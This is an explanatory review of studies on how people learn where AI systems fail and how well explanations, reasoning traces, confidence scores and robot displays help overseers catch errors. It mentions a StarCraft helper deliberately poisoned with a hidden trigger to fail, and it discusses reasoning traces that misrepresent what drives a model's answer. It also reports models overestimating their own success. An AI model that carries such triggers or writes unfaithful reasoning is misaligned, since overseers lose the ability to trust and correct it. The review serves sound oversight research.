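Bansal and colleagues varied three properties. The first, parsimony, is how simply one can describe the error boundary. The boundary "red and square" has one condition with two terms, and "red and square, or small and circular" has two such conditions. Players earned less when there were two conditions. But when there was only one, they earned more if it had more terms, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific. Extra terms also make a boundary less parsimonious by their definition, so the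 results don't show that a simpler boundary is always better. One narrow failure region seems easier to handle than two separate ones.

Dimensionality, a property of the task, is the number of features that describe each input. Players generally earned less as the number of visible features rose. The number of possible explanations for an error grows quickly as features are added. If every feature has two values, three features allow 12 two-term rules and ten allow 180.

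Stochasticity is how imperfectly the boundary separates errors from correct outputs. If Marvin is wrong about 85% of small circles and right about everything else, the boundary is somewhat stochastic. This can happen because the outcome is partly random, the AI has learned a simplified rule, or its errors depend on something the overseer can't see, in which case even perfectly regular errors can look erratic.

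The table shows the four versions they compared, with the average result of accepting Marvin's advice worked out from the payoffs.

| Marvin's error rate outside the failure region | Error rate inside it | Accepting outside | Accepting inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0% | 85% | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| 0% | 70% | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| 15% | 85% | +1 cent | −13 cents |

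In every row, the best strategy is to accept outside the failure region and compute inside it. In the first three versions, the share of players who chose the best action rose to 100% over time. In the last, where errors occurred on both sides of the boundary, it stayed close to 50%.

The third and fourth versions are useful to compare because in both, the error rate is 70 percentage points higher inside the region than outside it. A single error proves that the object belongs to the region if errors occur only there, but if they occur outside it too, an error is only a clue, and the player has to compare error rates over many objects.

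In the fourth version, players could also learn less from the money they won or lost. Accepting a recommendation outside the failure region gained only one cent on average, and the results varied widely. Of players who accepted 50 such recommendations, about one in eight would have lost money overall. A player who ignored Marvin and always pressed "compute" would have lost very little by doing so. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people find two-sided boundaries hard to learn, but their players also had little reason to learn this one.

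### What the game leaves out

The experiment's main limit is that players had no task knowledge and an override always produced the right answer. In the earlier formula for expected failures caught, this fixed the chance of recognising an error on review at 100%, so only a competence model could make a difference. The game shows that people can learn where an AI fails and earn more as a result, but it didn't test how much that knowledge helps someone who can judge the work, or someone who suspects an error but can't correct it.

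*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports three experiments in which people had to correct an AI's errors themselves. Some of them saw descriptions of how the AI performed on particular groups of inputs. These descriptions could improve the joint results of person and AI, but the benefit depended on how obvious the AI's failures already were and whether the person could fix them. A description adds little if people would have noticed the error anyway or have no better answer.

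Marvin's players also found out straight away whether each decision had paid off. Overseers who let a silent failure through get no such feedback.

### Steering around a planted failure

Players of a more complicated game did have task knowledge. In an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, one team paired people with an AI helper in a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team "poisoned" the helper so that it failed in specific situations. For example, if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the helper's units stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. The helper did badly in about a third of the attack waves.

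Participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II. They played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper again after studying explanations of its recorded actions. Druce and colleagues found that participants' mental models and scores did not improve significantly before the explanations, but both improved afterwards. Participants also got better at choosing when to use the helper. Those who understood the rule used their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, which prevented the failure.

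The StarCraft players prevented a failure they could foresee, while Marvin's players could only accept or override a finished recommendation. Preventing a foreseeable failure is different from detecting one, and the study did not test whether the StarCraft players would have noticed an unfamiliar failure. Because everyone saw the explanations last, practice may account for part of the improvement. The explanations also covered the reasons for the helper's actions, so the gain may not come from the competence model alone.

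Before receiving the explanations, many participants were confident in wrong ideas about the helper. Some saw a few bad failures and decided it was useless. Others described it as scared of big enemies. Some understood a correct explanation but still rejected it because no human player would fail that way.

### Guessing a language model's limits

People seem to make the same assumption about language models, expecting them to find hard what humans find hard. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls this human projection. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of 414 school mathematics problems right, compared with 67% for people, and its errors did not correlate with how difficult people found the problems. Participants asked to predict its answers still expected it to do worse on the problems that people found harder. Their estimates fell with human difficulty about half as steeply as other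 participants' estimates for a randomly chosen person.

In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI. After each decision, they learned whether their choice had succeeded.

| Type of problem | Success rate of people | Success rate of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a typewriter effect, 55% of participants found this policy and 34% ended up choosing the AI for both types of problem. When the experimenters presented the AI as a neutral "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% ended up choosing the AI for both types.

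A lack of data may partly explain the difficulty. A participant who split the 30 easy problems evenly would have seen 15 results from each option, too few to reliably distinguish a 78% success rate from a 66% one. The mistake also had a fairly small effect. Over ten problems of each type, the best policy yields an average of 14.4 successes, and using the AI for everything yields 13.2. But a lack of data can't explain why the AI's presentation made a difference, since both groups faced the same success rates.

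People also tend to treat an AI's ability as a single quantity. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, studied this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. They applied it to beliefs about scores. If participant i thinks that another agent has ability aᵢ and that question set j has difficulty dⱼ for that agent, the score the participant expects depends on

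aᵢ − dⱼ

The 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Kelly and colleagues had chosen AIs and people with similar accuracy on each topic. Without feedback, participants expected the AI to outscore them by 3 points and the other person to outscore them by only 0.8.

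Two thirds of participants learned the true scores after every set. Their estimates improved over the first four to six sets and then changed little. Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others. But they assumed that its abilities were much more closely linked than another person's, and at the end their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average. Leaning somewhat towards the average is sensible with so little data, but participants did so more for the AI, even though its scores varied across topics in nearly the same way as the other people's. An overseer who makes this mistake will check too little of the AI's work on its worst topics.

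Seeing an AI answer one question often does little to change people's expectations of how it will answer another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and asked again. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates didn't change. When they did, the change was fairly predictable from the text of the questions. The statistical model they trained on these data predicts a change of mind more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

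They call the rule that people follow the "human generalisation function" and give an example of why it matters. One AI can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second AI is more capable, but a user who sees it solve a few problems may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If the user gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong. A user who gives the first AI only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

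Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models by how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' actual successes and failures. A weight, α, sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one, and someone with that weight should use the AI only when their confidence is at least

α ÷ (1 + α)

The payoffs in the Marvin game correspond to an α of 4, which gives the same 80% threshold. For a user with a 50% threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the models, with a score of 0.569. At a 99% threshold, it matched them worst. This suggests that a stronger AI can lead people to trust it where they shouldn't. However, the models' scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they rest on simulated beliefs after a single observed answer.

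A newer experiment found weaker evidence that people object to failures on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

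If participants had multiplied the reward by the success rate they had seen, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their actual bids changed much less. They may have been cautious, or unsure of the instructions they had to write for the tool. The main comparisons used average bids, so they measure how much people relied on the tool, but not whether people had learned which diagrams it would get wrong.

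Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the pattern of an AI's failures fits what people expect and how clearly people perceive that pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what it can and can't do and use it without hesitation. Anthis and colleagues propose experiments in which the pattern is sometimes easy to notice and sometimes hidden. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error.

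### Are the boundaries of general-purpose models simple enough to learn?

Marvin's errors followed a rule that could be stated in a few words. A general-purpose language model accepts any text, so people have no short list of features to learn from, and its failures may follow no rule that a person would think of. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Llama-2 70B, which correctly tracked the players in a football team as they swapped positions but failed on an almost identically worded problem.

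Some failures do cluster in ways that people can describe. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a group of inputs is worth warning people about:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct outputs in the group

They applied these to 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by which of 49 educational standards each problem tests. They then looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that at least a third of the answers were wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which contained 11.2% of its errors.

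If the standards have equal numbers of problems, GPT-4o's one group makes up about 2% of the problems. An overseer who reviewed only that group would find errors more than five times as often as one who reviewed problems at random, but would miss about 89% of the errors. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the overseer would have to remember five groups, and more than 60% of the errors would still lie outside them.

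These figures depend on the labels. Errors that look scattered across educational standards might cluster under a description nobody has tried. People also have to recognise when a pattern applies. When Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people about a model's weaknesses, most became better at predicting its failures. On a few subjects, though, their predictions got worse, apparently because they applied a pattern to questions it didn't fit.

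Knowledge of where one AI fails may not carry over well to another. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably 18 current language models answer questions, examined 385 prompts that at least one model got wrong at least once. On average, about 4 of the 18 models got each of these prompts wrong (1,492 prompt-model pairs in total). An overseer who knows which prompts one model fails can't assume that another will fail the same ones.

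People are better at predicting the failures of some narrower systems. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites evidence that people can often predict when an AI will misclassify an image. Poor light, motion blur and partly hidden objects make images harder for AI systems, as people naturally expect. When people and AI find the same things difficult, overseers can make a reasonable first guess about where the AI will fail by considering what they would find hard themselves. But image systems also make puzzling errors, and people tend to underestimate a detector's reliability after it fails on an image that looks easy to them.

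A language model's failures can be predictable from its internal activity even when people can't predict them. *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, published in February 2026, reports that simple statistical tools called linear probes can use this activity to estimate whether a model will solve a mathematics or coding problem before it writes anything. The paper also found that the difficulty encoded in the activity differs systematically from human judgments of difficulty and changes with how the model generates its answer. This resembles the mismatch Bansal and colleagues described, in which errors look random to a person because they depend on features the person can't see.

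An overseer might avoid this problem by asking the AI how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models from three families for this estimate before each of 1,140 coding tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. Such estimates could help an overseer decide which outputs to review first, but they are too optimistic to show when it is safe to stop reviewing.

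## Knowing how an AI reaches its decisions

An overseer who has learned from experience where an AI fails knows only about the kinds of failure that have already happened. A process model, which describes the inputs an AI uses and what it does with them, could also cover failures that nobody has seen yet. An overseer with such a model can work out what would make the AI fail, and may notice that it is deciding for a bad reason before any harm results.

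*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts could see how each factor changed the prediction. The model treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk, and the experts suspected that it had learned a spurious correlation. They could object to the rule without waiting for the model to misjudge a patient.

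The argument assumes that explanations help people understand the AI well enough to predict what it will do, and that being able to predict it helps them catch its errors. The evidence for the first assumption is mixed, and the evidence for the second is even weaker.

### Teaching people how a system works

Ordinary users can quickly learn the basics of a fairly complicated system. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 62 people a music recommender called AuPair to use for five days. Everyone had a 15-minute introduction to its controls. About half had another 15 minutes on how it chose songs, including how it extracted features from audio files and identified similar artists from the words people write about them.

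On the first and last days, participants answered six multiple-choice questions about how to get a particular result from the recommender. A right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as −1, and the researchers multiplied each by the participant's confidence, from 1 to 4:

score = Σ (correctness × confidence)

Scores could therefore run from −24 to 24. The group with the extra teaching scored significantly higher on both days, and neither group's average changed significantly over the five days of use. But among people without the extra teaching, average confidence in their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the taught group's 5.3.

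It is less clear whether this knowledge was useful. The taught group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists, and the accuracy of people's mental models did not predict their satisfaction. People whose mental models improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the recommender had been worth the effort, but this improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. Kulesza and colleagues also could not count the errors people caught, because only the listener can say whether a song was a bad choice.

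### Predicting what an AI will do

A stricter test of a process model is whether a person can predict the AI's output. Researchers call a system simulatable if people can do this. In a forward simulation test, people see a new input and predict the output. In a counterfactual test, they see an input, the AI's output and perhaps an explanation, then predict the output for a slightly different input.

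In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One AI judged whether a film review was positive, and another judged from a table of facts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the AI's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The researchers balanced the cases that the AI got right and wrong, so that students couldn't succeed just by working out the correct answer.

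Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which lists the features with the most influence on a particular output, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. A "prototype" method, which shows the typical example most similar to the input by the AI's measure, raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by nearly 10 points, from 63%. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance if no explanation worked, so two successes are modest evidence. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

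Later researchers applied the same idea to text that language models generate. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's behavior more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones.

### Easier to predict, harder to correct

People can be able to predict what a model will do and still fail to correct its errors. The clearest evidence comes from four experiments with 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. They all saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind the predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. In the two-feature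 version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000.

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than people who saw a black box, so showing people how a model works does not ensure that they understand it.

The researchers then used the formula to predict that their model would overprice an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms, because it gave bathrooms so much weight. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula had the information to predict this error too, but in three of the four experiments their estimates were closer to the model's inflated price than those of participants who saw a black box.

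| Experiment | What participants did | Effect of seeing the formula on correction of the inflated price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guessed the model's prediction, saw it, then gave their own price | Less correction |
| 2 | The same, with prices scaled down to typical US levels | Less correction |
| 3 | Gave their own price before they learned about the model, then revised it | No significant difference |
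| 4, without a warning | Saw the model's prediction, then gave their own price | Less correction |
| 4, with a warning that the apartment was unusual | Saw the model's prediction, then gave their own price | No significant difference |

The invented apartment had no true price, so these results show how far people moved away from the model, not how accurate they were. But the first two experiments included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced. People who saw the formula estimated this apartment's price less accurately than people who saw a black box, and people who had no model did better than those who had one.

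Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that two things went wrong. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people who knew the formula correctly guessed that the model would give a high price, and they had that guess in mind when they chose their own price. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low. This mistake may have helped them choose a more sensible price.

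Anchoring on one's own guess can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step. The other possible explanation is information overload, since people who are busy with a formula may not notice that the apartment itself is strange. This fits the finding that seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference once everyone had been warned about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

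### Explanations that make people agree

A formula describes a whole model, but most explanations people see concern a single output. Earlier studies had often found that such explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues, whose first author also led the study of the assembly-line game, noticed that in nearly all of these studies the AI was more accurate than its users. In one, the task was to classify hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive. People were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the AI.

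They therefore used AIs about as accurate as people, in experiments with 1,626 participants. The AIs were right about 84% of the time when judging whether a beer or book review was positive, and 65% of the time on questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

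People working alone were 82% accurate on the beer reviews. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and law school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have made people less suspicious of the AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

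Book reviews were a partial exception, since explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, which may have taught them to rely on it less.

Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In a sample of participants' descriptions of what they had done, 17 people mentioned checking it, while 29 said they had used the explanation to skim the text faster.

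### Why prediction doesn't lead to detection

Using the earlier notation, let h(x) be the AI's output for an input x, and let y(x) be the correct answer. The AI fails when

h(x) ≠ y(x)

A simulation test measures how well people can predict an AI's output, h(x). An overseer reviewing a finished output can already see h(x), but still needs the correct answer, y(x), or some sign that the two are likely to differ. For example, someone who knows that a pricing formula adds $350,000 per bathroom still has to realise that a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment isn't worth that much. This takes knowledge of the task, and many explanations show how an AI works without showing when it fails.

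Knowing how an AI reaches its decisions is therefore most useful to someone who also knows the task. The pneumonia experts found the asthma rule suspicious because they knew about asthma. A person without medical knowledge could have learned the rule, predicted every output and seen nothing wrong.

People may also take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which explanations from other people led listeners to agree even when the explanations were wrong. The apartment experiments support this less clearly. In the first, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who saw the eight-feature black box. The second found no significant difference in confidence, and the two groups did not differ in how closely they followed the model on ordinary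 apartments in either experiment.

Sometimes an AI has no general decision process for an overseer to learn. Before their StarCraft study, Druce and colleagues trained an agent to play Amidar, an old video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent moved towards enemies and then turned away at the last moment, which looked like skilful dodging. But the team couldn't get sensible explanations of its moves, so they changed the game to test it. When they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score fell sharply. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no consistent way of dealing with enemies. An observer who believed that it dodged enemies could have predicted many of its moves in normal play, but would have been badly wrong about what it would do in an easier game.

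### Were the explanations or the tasks too weak?

Supporters of explanations can argue that these experiments were not a fair test. Participants in the review study took about 17 seconds to judge each review, so they could read it and decide for themselves. Most of the participants were also crowd workers, and a doctor who works with one system for years might get more from its explanations.

The same study tested whether better explanations would help. One of the researchers chose the most convincing phrases in each review, and people preferred these explanations to the AI's own but were not significantly more accurate with them. This is strong evidence against the idea that making explanations more convincing is enough to improve accuracy, but much weaker evidence against process models, because the phrases a researcher finds convincing don't show what the AI used to make its decision.

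The StarCraft study described earlier is the best counterexample, but players learned from its explanations both how the AI helper chose its actions and when it failed. They read the explanations aloud, reflected on them, and compared clear examples of good and bad behaviour. A separate display showed the helper's estimate of how well it would do.

An earlier version of the same project failed because the game and the AI it required were so complicated that Druce and colleagues judged it impossible to explain the AI to non-experts in the hour available. They suggest that a person may sometimes achieve more with a simpler, more consistent AI than with a more capable one that is hard to understand.

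### Reading a language model's reasoning

Many language models write out a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, which is a kind of explanation that earlier systems could not supply. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users said they reviewed these traces sometimes or often, although the researchers had deliberately recruited people who knew such models well.

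*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether traces help people judge answers they mostly can't check. High school graduates saw difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

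The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for d′ to the study's figures, counting each rejected answer as flagged.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
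| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, but their figures are somewhat more favorable to traces. People who read the trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, so they raised fewer false alarms. They did not catch more errors, since both groups rejected 46% of the wrong answers. People shown arguments for and against the answer rejected 53%. With only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones per group, chance could explain differences of this size.

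The advantage of two-sided explanations is also uncertain because the earlier experiments with reviews and law school questions found no significant benefit from explaining two possible answers instead of one. The exam problems were much harder for participants to solve on their own, so an argument against the AI may have been more useful to them.

Whether a reader finds a trace helpful may also matter. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, and 36% when they did not. Their judgments were correct 56% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. Confusing traces may have been a useful warning, because most of the answers that came with them were wrong.

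The format of an AI's reasoning can affect whether people find a mistake in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats and planted a single error in some of the examples. With a plain step-by-step trace, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct traces. With a format that presents a plan before the steps that carry it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. More participants preferred the planned format (26%) than the plain one (22%).

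Each participant judged each format for errors only once, so the difference in false alarms amounts to about three judgments. The difference in how well participants found the faulty step is larger and more convincing. It suggests that extra structure can make errors in reasoning harder to find, even when the reasoning looks easier to check.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that participants who agreed with a model's judgment were less likely to examine its reasoning. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect, as with the AI-drafted medical notes described earlier.

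### Does the written reasoning match what the model computed?

Both of these studies asked people to find errors in an AI's reasoning trace. Finding such errors would give an overseer a process model only if the trace reflected what determined the AI's answer. Researchers call such a trace faithful.

Lim and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that a model's reasoning trace can misrepresent the factors that determine its answer. Suppose a model grades essays partly by length but writes only about the quality of the argument. An overseer who searches the trace for a bad reason won't find one and will form the wrong process model.

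Palod and colleagues also cite evidence that whether a trace is correct is only loosely related to whether the answer is. If so, checking the trace would tell an overseer little about whether the answer is right. Much of this evidence comes from their own research group. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the reasoning, so users may be reading a summary of a trace that may not itself reflect how the model reached its answer.

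Readers may not be able to tell whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with faithful ones when they saw each in isolation. An unfaithful reasoning trace can still contain a valid argument that helps someone check the answer, but it is much less useful for predicting what the model will do on the next problem.

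### Showing how confident the AI is

Confidence scores can help an overseer decide which of an AI's outputs to doubt, as a process model would, although they don't show how the AI reaches an answer. In the study of beer and book reviews, the AI made eight errors on each set of 50, and seven were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. An overseer with time to check half of each set would have come across seven errors by starting with the least confident answers, and about four by choosing at random.

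Some participants used the scores in this way. Of the 90 who mentioned using confidence, 24 described a threshold below which they were likely to distrust the AI, usually between 80% and 100%. People who saw only the answer and the confidence score did about as well as people who also saw explanations. But everyone who had the AI's help saw the score, so the experiment can't show how much the score contributed to the improvement over working alone.

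Confidence scores are useful only if they are reasonably calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The AI that judged the reviews was poorly calibrated until Bansal and colleagues corrected its scores. Xiong and colleagues (2024), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that language models are often overconfident when asked to state their confidence, particularly on tasks that need specialised knowledge.

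Even well-calibrated scores may not improve decisions. Palod and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Participants couldn't distinguish right from wrong answers that had similar scores. An overseer who sees a score of 60% can tell that the answer is doubtful, but still needs to know enough to replace it with a better one.

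In *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, Parakh, Bowers and Feigh review other studies of displayed uncertainty and find that the results conflict. They suggest that the effect depends on the user's mental model. A low confidence score should make people rely less on that answer, but it may increase their trust in the system as a whole because the AI appears to recognise its limits. They have designed an experiment to test this but haven't reported results.

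If a confidence display increases people's general trust in the AI, the most dangerous errors will be those it makes with high confidence. In each set of reviews, one of the eight errors was among the answers the AI was most confident about. An overseer who checked only the half it was less confident about would have missed that error. To catch it, they would have needed a reason other than low confidence to check the answer.

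## People supervising robots

An overseer reviewing a written answer can usually take time, but someone supervising a robot often has to judge an action before it is finished, because nobody can undo a collision. This makes it more important to predict what the robot will do. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, say that a mental model of a robot may include things such as its intentions, objectives, capabilities and way of making decisions.

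Suppose a delivery robot is heading towards a parked bicycle. The supervisor has to predict the robot's motion (how sharply it can turn), its perception (whether it has detected the bicycle), its capability (whether it can get past with a heavy load) and its goal (whether it is trying to pass the bicycle or stop beside it). Capability belongs to the competence model, and the other three mostly belong to the process model. A mistake about any of them can lead the supervisor to step in too late or unnecessarily.

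### The states a supervisor believes are safe

*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) presents a mathematical model of a supervisor's beliefs about how a robot moves. The robot's state is its position and heading. The safe set, Ω, contains every state from which the robot can still avoid all obstacles, even if outside disturbances push it towards them. The supervisor's own idea of how the robot moves implies a different set, Ω_S, of states they believe are safe. In the model, the supervisor intervenes when the robot leaves Ω_S and not before.

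| | x is in Ω_S (the supervisor believes it is safe) | x is outside Ω_S (the supervisor believes it is dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| x is in Ω (safe) | The supervisor rightly does nothing | Needless intervention |
| x is outside Ω (dangerous) | Missed danger | Justified intervention |

The simulated robots moved at a speed of 3 and had a maximum turning rate of 1, so the tightest circle they could drive had a radius of 3 ÷ 1 = 3 units. A robot driving straight at a long wall would have to start turning at least 3 units away. One participant's decisions best fitted a belief that the maximum turning rate was 0.75, which implies a radius of 4. That person would intervene when the robot was between 3 and 4 units from the wall, although it could still turn in time. Someone who believed the rate was 1.5 would expect a radius of 2 and would wait too long to prevent a crash.

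The safe set shows only whether a robot can avoid an obstacle. The robot must also detect the obstacle, and in the experiment the robots did so only 80% of the time. Participants had to remove the obstacles that the robots missed, and could identify them only from the robots' movements. They lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash, so removing one was worthwhile only when a crash seemed more likely than not.

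A robot that turns only at the edge of Ω, the set of states from which it can still avoid the obstacle, will worry a cautious supervisor, who can't tell whether it has detected the obstacle. McPherson and colleagues therefore made robots turn at the edge of Ω_S, the set of states the supervisor considers safe. If the estimate of Ω_S is right, a robot that crosses its edge must have missed the obstacle.

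To estimate each person's set, the researchers let participants drive a robot for one minute, then asked them to mark where they would intervene as a robot approached an obstacle. Participants then supervised three teams of robots.

| Where the robots turned away | Average needless interventions per trial |
|---|---|
| At the edge of the true safe set | 12.54 |
| At the edge of the set estimated for that person | 7.31 |
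| At the edge of a safe set calculated with obstacles twice their real size | 4.68 |

Adapting the robots to each person significantly reduced needless interventions (p = .0328). But keeping the robots well away from every obstacle worked at least as well, so the gain may have come from turning earlier rather than from matching each person's beliefs. Participants did not report significantly more trust in the adapted robots.

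This method changes the robot and leaves the person's mistaken belief in place, which can work only if the supervisor is too cautious. If a supervisor thinks the robot can turn within 2 units when it needs 3, changing where it turns can't make that belief true, so someone has to correct the supervisor. McPherson and colleagues assumed that supervisors never overestimate a robot's agility, and they excluded participants whose marks suggested otherwise. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about missed dangers, and its results do not include the share of obstacles that the robot failed to detect but people caught.

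### Experience and the timing of interventions

Inexperienced supervisors seem to step in too early. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. Participants could intervene once in each system by sending the robot to a point of their choice. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered.

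Novices intervened earlier than the others, and the robot did not cover significantly more ground with their help than it did alone. People with more experience gave the robot time to free itself, and their interventions helped more. Novices were still about as confident in their interventions as the most experienced group (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), although only 19 of the 27 participants had usable confidence ratings.

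Most of the planned failures were easy to see because the robot got stuck. In one of the four missions, it kept moving but chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. This was a silent failure, since a robot driving smoothly down the wrong tunnel looks much like one that is working well. Only a few participants noticed and corrected it, and the robot did better alone than with human help.

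These results don't show which kind of knowledge the novices lacked. Jiang and colleagues classified participants by their background in robotics, AI and similar simulations, but didn't measure what participants believed about this robot. The experienced group also had only five members.

### Showing people the moments that matter

Experience takes time to acquire, and most of what a supervisor sees in that time is uneventful. Huang and colleagues tried to speed this up by showing people only critical states, in which the choice of action makes a large difference. For example, how a car responds when the one in front brakes hard matters much more than whether it drifts slightly to the left on an empty motorway.

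They let the robot's own estimates pick out these states. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward that the robot expects if it takes action a in state s. A state is critical if

(highest Q(s, a)) − (average Q(s, a) over all actions) > t

where t is a chosen threshold. If three possible actions are worth 10, 9 and 8, the difference is 1 and the state is probably not critical. If they are worth 10, −40 and −60, the difference is 40.

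Because the selection depends on the robot's estimates, it can also show what the robot has failed to learn. A passenger should worry if a self-driving car does not treat a pedestrian in the road as critical. But to notice this, the passenger has to know which situations are dangerous and realise that one is missing from the examples.

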